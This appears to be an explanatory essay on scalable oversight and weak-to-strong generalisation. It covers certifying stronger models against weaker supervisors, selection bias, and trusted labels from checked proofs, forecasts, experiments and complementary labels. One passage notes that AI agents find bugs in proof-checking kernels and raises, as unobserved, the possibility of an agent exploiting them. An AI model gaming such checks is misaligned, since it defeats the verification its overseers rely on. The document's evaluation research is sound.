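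The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on tasks not used in the search. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths solutions and 0.47 on checking code. The code result was much lower than the result on chat preferences, but still double that of the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer there. Wen and colleagues allowed themselves to retune the methods' settings for each task, so these figures may be slightly too high if test scores guided the retuning.

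A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list its PGR on the chat data as 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may do better. The method corrects doubtful labels using the large model's own preferences, which were too weak to be useful in this trial, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit them well enough. One trial of one method doesn't show that the approach fails at this scale, but it does show that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a measurable improvement in a production model.

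### Labels that choose a student cannot also certify it

If an evaluator uses the same labels to pick the best of many students and to test the winner, luck can make an ordinary student look good. Suppose 20 students are all exactly as accurate as their supervisor. The evaluator labels 40 disagreements for each student and requires 26 wins, which each student has a 4% chance of achieving. If the results are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one student passes, so an evaluator who reports only the best result has a false-alarm rate far above the intended 5%.

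A second set of labels solves the problem. The evaluator can use the first set freely to compare methods, adjust settings and decide when to stop training. The evaluator then commits to one student and tests it on 40 new disagreements. If that student is no better than its supervisor, it has only a 4% chance of passing, however lucky it was in the first round.

The second set is a valid test only once. An evaluator who sees the student fail, changes the method and tests again on the same items is using those items for selection. Keeping them on a server that returns only a score doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator can still use the score to choose the next method.

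A stricter threshold can sometimes replace the second set. With 20 students, the evaluator could require 30 wins out of 40, which keeps each student's false-alarm rate within 0.25% and the overall chance of a false certificate below 5%. But a student whose true win rate on disagreements is 69% would pass only 27% of the time, compared with 78% under the original threshold. The correction also assumes that the evaluator fixed the list of students before seeing any scores, so it doesn't cover agents that use each score to design the next student.

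Burns and colleagues followed a version of this rule. They scored methods against true labels many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The rule also applies to sandwiching. After several rounds of the outer loop, the experts' grades have helped to choose the technique, so the final test needs questions that weren't used in earlier rounds.

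The kind of data an evaluator holds back determines what the test can establish. New items from the same task can certify a particular student on that task, while new tasks test whether a method tends to produce good students. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using new tasks to test methods that AI agents discover. Someone with no trusted labels for the task at hand has only evidence from other tasks. A person who had seen the agents' second method succeed on chat preferences and maths might have trusted it on code, where it hurt performance.

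### From tasks that experts can grade to tasks that nobody can

The main objection to relying on these experiments is that success on tasks with expert graders may not carry over to tasks without them. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions much like the test questions, along with good answers. Drawing out that knowledge may be easier than drawing out knowledge that no person has written down. Burns and colleagues also found some evidence against this worry in an experiment with images, where students whose earlier training used no labels still did much better than their supervisor.

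In a more worrying experiment, they added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the training that encourages confidence. The supervisor was as accurate as before, so the drop came from how easy its answers were to copy. This is an extreme case, but a model that is very good at predicting what people will say could come close to it.

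A reader of Cotra's proposal made the related objection that people may reward work that looks good to them but isn't. The reader compared this to a business owner who knows no law getting a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. Although people have faced this problem for centuries, the reader would still expect an owner with legal training to get a much better contract. Cotra agreed that this is a major problem but thought that attempts at sandwiching would help researchers make progress on it.

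Cotra answers the broader objection with an argument from continuity. Suppose a technique lets less capable people match experts in many fields, works for people at several levels of ability, and never draws on the experts' knowledge. Then there is no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly less capable than the best people to slightly more capable. On this view, researchers can do most of the development while experts can still check the results.

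Cotra also suggests a check for models that are already better than everyone at a task, such as picking stocks. Researchers would train one model with feedback from top analysts and another with feedback from ordinary people, giving both groups the best available assistance. If the assistance works, expertise should no longer matter and the two models should behave alike. A large difference between them would show that at least one falls short. Agreement would be weaker evidence of success, because the models may share mistakes that come from the assistance.

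The continuity argument is reasonable for small steps if the technique has worked across many fields and levels of ability, but the record so far is uneven. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, making the student larger while keeping the same supervisor tended to raise the PGR on language tasks and lower it on chess puzzles. An evaluator with a new task that nobody can grade would not know which trend to expect.

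The more modest claim that students usually outperform their supervisors has a better record, but that record is hard to turn into a certificate. Even after 20 successes on 20 tasks, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The evaluator would also need other grounds for assuming that a task nobody can grade resembles those 20, all of which researchers could grade.

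## Where can trusted labels come from when the student exceeds every expert?

A trusted label only has to be correct for reasons that don't depend on the student or the supervisor, so it can come from someone who couldn't have answered the question unaided. For example, anyone can read a thermometer at noon and find out which of two weather forecasters was right. Computer-checked proofs, later events, physical measurements and problems built from a known answer can all supply such labels, though each covers only some questions.

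### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how few people can follow it.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

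A checked proof certifies the statement in the code, which may not be the one in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this false version, so the error would be noticed. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

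Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, which can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

The kernel can also have bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the response, which is to recheck proofs with several independent kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche checks all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof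 of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless asked to.

Most of the effort in formal verification used to go into writing the formal proofs. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Proofs in ordinary language still need human graders. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers recruited 30 mathematicians to grade AI systems' proofs at a two-day meeting at Harvard, with two or three referees for each submission.

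Comparing two labellers by proofs can mislead an evaluator who ignores the items that nobody proves. Suppose each item is a conjecture to be labelled true or false, and the student is right on only 105 of the 260 items where it disagrees with the supervisor. The student can prove 52 of those 105 answers, and nobody proves any of the supervisor's. An evaluator who counted only the proved items would see the student win 52 out of 52, even though it is worse than its supervisor.

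Counting every unproved item as a loss for the student solves this problem. In the earlier sign test on 40 random disagreements, the student would then have to prove its answer on at least 26. The limit on false certificates still holds, because the student cannot prove a false answer. However, a better student will fail the test if it can't prove enough of its correct answers.

### Events that settle a forecast

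If the student predicts that a bill will pass and the supervisor predicts that it won't, the vote shows who was right. If the student made its prediction before the vote, the answer can't have leaked into its training.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests of this kind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93% of the time.

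That figure implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals, so the contest certified neither team as better. Detecting a lead as small as 0.26 points with 80% probability would take roughly 900 times as many questions. The result also depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, and on the individual leaderboard, four of the professionals beat every bot.

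A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, points the same way. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

Events are easy to observe, but the evaluator has to wait for them, so contests favour questions that resolve within months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the Metaculus results on this ground. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but it is right that success on short-term questions may not extend to long-term ones.

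Some forecasts never get a label. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of forecasting how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will observe what would have happened if the other had won.

### Physical measurements

An experiment can settle a disagreement about the physical world in the same way, without waiting for events to happen on their own. If the student and supervisor disagree about whether 40 compounds dissolve in water, a technician with no opinion on the matter can put each one in water and see whether it dissolves.

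An experimental result shows what happened under the test conditions. It may not hold at another temperature, and it doesn't show that the labeller's explanation was right. A badly calibrated instrument can also give wrong readings, however often the technician repeats the measurement. A solubility test can cost a few pence, but a clinical trial can take years of work, and some experiments would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

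Ethical limits can also bias the sample. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, but doctors won't take one from a patient who seems healthy. If they biopsy only the patients whose scans the supervisor flagged, the evaluator can't check the tumours that only the student reported.

### Problems built from the answer

A programmer who puts a fault into a working program knows where it is, even if no expert could find it. Problems of this kind take little effort to make, and they can be too hard for their author to solve.

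Tests with planted faults certify that a labeller can recover a planted answer. But planted faults may be unlike the ones programmers make by accident, so a student could be better than its supervisor at finding planted faults and worse at finding accidental ones. The program could also contain another fault that nobody intended, so the planted answer may not be the only correct one.

The only problem that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve in Chandra and colleagues' physics test was of this type, and no other model solved it either. It gave a curve and asked for a differential equation of a certain kind that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues note that the problem's author had information the models lacked, and that the solution relied on some play on the terms in the question. They kept the problem because physicists sometimes have to work backwards from imprecise data. An evaluator can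 make such problems fairer by checking whether the student's equation produces the curve, and accepting any equation that does.

### When the student and the answer key disagree

On the other problems in that test, several of Astra's apparent errors were errors in the experts' answer key. As a student approaches or exceeds the level of the experts who wrote the key, a growing share of its apparent errors will be the experts' mistakes. Across all six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, the reviewers examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

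Regrading a benchmark with new answers can change scores greatly. GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Auditors worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems and regraded the model, which scored 83% before they repaired any of the questions.

When the student disagrees with the answer key, an evaluator should check which is right, and should review the student's apparent wins as well as its losses. Suppose the student matches the key on 22 of its 40 disagreements with the supervisor and needs 26 to be certified. A reviewer who checks only the 18 losses finds that the key was wrong on four, which raises the student's score to 26 and certifies it. If the reviewer had also checked the 22 wins and found four mistakes there, the score would have returned to 22.

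The reviewer doesn't have to be better than the student. An expert who has made a subtle mistake may recognise it when they see a different solution, as the physicists did. But an expert can also accept a convincing wrong argument, so it helps to present both solutions without saying who wrote them.

Another AI model may not settle a dispute between AI judges and a human grader. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three AI judges passed a proof only if they all approved it, and their verdicts differed from a human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. Its verdicts matched the judges' on 18 and the human's on 22. Some disputes concerned conventions, such as whether a competitor may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

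Even a corrected answer key may cover too few problems to certify the student. On a set of 50 physics problems, Astra solved every problem that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, and three more. If the two models were equally good, all three of those problems would favor Astra by chance 12.5% of the time. This is above the 5% limit, so 50 problems were not enough to certify Astra as the better model.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

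A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments, which it calls complementary labels. A complementary label identifies a wrong option, while an ordinary label gives the right one.

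Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to one specialist. For every question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label. Otherwise it gets a complementary label, which only rules out that option.

Let *A* be the student's accuracy. On the questions with complementary labels, the specialist never rules out a correct answer. If the student's answer is wrong, it is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the random choice of specialist makes each of these equally likely to be the one ruled out. The specialist therefore rules out the student's answer at this rate:

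clash rate = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × clash rate

For example, if specialists rule out the student's answer on 5% of four-option questions, the student's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%.

Multiplying the clash rate by *K* − 1 also multiplies its sampling error. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the evaluator needs:

complementary labels per ordinary label = 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*

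This figure is about 3.4 for this student and 71 for a student that is right on only 20% of questions with 16 options. It is exactly 1 on yes-or-no items like those in the running example, because ruling out one answer shows that the other is correct.

Comparing two labellers can take more labels than this formula suggests. In the earlier example with more than two options, the student was right in 30% of disagreements, the supervisor in 20% and neither in the rest, and the evaluator needed about 300 ordinary labels. With four options, a specialist would rule out the supervisor's answer in 27% of those disagreements and the student's in 23%. Detecting such a small difference takes about 2,800 complementary labels. However, a quarter of the questions happen to reach the right specialist and so produce ordinary labels. If the evaluator uses these as well, about 900 questions are enough.

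The method assumes that exactly one option is right and that specialists never make mistakes about their own option. It also requires the evaluator to choose specialists at random. Suppose a student is right on 70% of four-option questions and otherwise always picks the most tempting wrong option. If the evaluator mostly consulted specialists on far-fetched options, and they ruled out the tempting one half as often as they would under random choice, the clash rate would be 5% instead of 10%, and the student's accuracy would appear to be 85%.

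Yin and colleagues tested the estimator with labels they generated from known answers, so their results don't show how reliable real specialists would be. They used enough complementary labels to match the precision of 300 ordinary ones, or 120 on the smallest benchmark. Across five tests of small OpenAI models, the average estimates differed from the accuracy on the full data by 2 to 4 points, which would be close enough to detect a ten-point lead but not a two-point one.

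This approach suits a student that knows more than any one specialist by covering all their fields. But if a student understands heart disease better than the cardiologists, they may wrongly rule out its correct answers. Many questions also lack a fixed list of options, although Yin and colleagues suggest that some can be given one. For example, engineers looking for the cause of a failure can each say whether it lies in their own component.

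### From the items that can be checked to the rest

For many tasks, these sources will provide labels for only some of the items. The student's overall lead is a weighted average:

overall lead = checkable share × lead there + uncheckable share × lead there

Suppose the evaluator can check 30% of the items and finds that the student leads by 10 points on them. On the other 70%, the student and supervisor disagree 26% of the time. Without labels or further assumptions, the student's lead on those items could be anywhere from −26 to +26 points. The overall lead is therefore between about −15 points (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 26) and +21 points (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 26).

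| Uncheckable disagreements the student wins | Lead on uncheckable items | Overall lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −26 points | −15 points |
| 42% | −4 points | about 0 |
| 50% | 0 | +3 points |
| 69% | +10 points | +10 points |
| 100% | +26 points | +21 points |

Labeling more checkable items would not narrow this range. At these rates, a ten-point lead on checkable items would guarantee an overall lead only if those items made up more than 72% of the total.

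However, the student can do somewhat worse on the uncheckable items and still be better overall. If the student and supervisor also disagree on 26% of the checkable items, the student wins 69% of those disagreements. It is then better overall if it wins more than 42% of the disagreements on uncheckable items, so the evaluator needs an argument that its win rate falls by less than 27 points.

Performance on items the evaluator can check is the strongest evidence of performance on the rest when chance decides which items are checkable. For example, if a hospital learns outcomes only for patients who still live nearby, the student probably does about as well on patients who moved away. The evidence is weaker when items are checkable because they are short and precise, and weaker still if the student trained on such items, which could give it an advantage on them that it lacks on others.

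Physics gives some reason for caution. Ansari and colleagues found that leading models answer nearly all well-posed questions correctly, but the AI agents they assigned to several open problems had not fully solved any. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question. In their experience, which they could not quantify, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck. A correct final answer can also come from a faulty derivation, and *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing and extending physics papers, stresses that matching numbers do not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

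These findings show that models do worse on open-ended work, but the student's lead also depends on how much worse its supervisor does on that work. Physicists, for example, had not solved those open problems either. In forecasting, where the comparison with people is more direct, Alexander thinks researchers don't yet know how quickly AI systems' success declines on less conventional questions.

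An evaluator can sort the checkable items by how much time or money each label took, then check whether the student's win rate declines. If the student wins 69% of disagreements on the items that took the least and 68% on those that took the most, a fall to 42% on items that would take slightly more would be surprising. If its win rate drops from 80% to 55%, the evaluator has no good reason to expect the decline to stop there.

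Forecasts allow a more direct test. The evaluator could record both labellers' predictions for events one, five and ten years away, and see whether the student's win rate changes as the longer-range questions resolve. The ten-year results would arrive long after people had stopped using the student, but they would help evaluators judge its successors.
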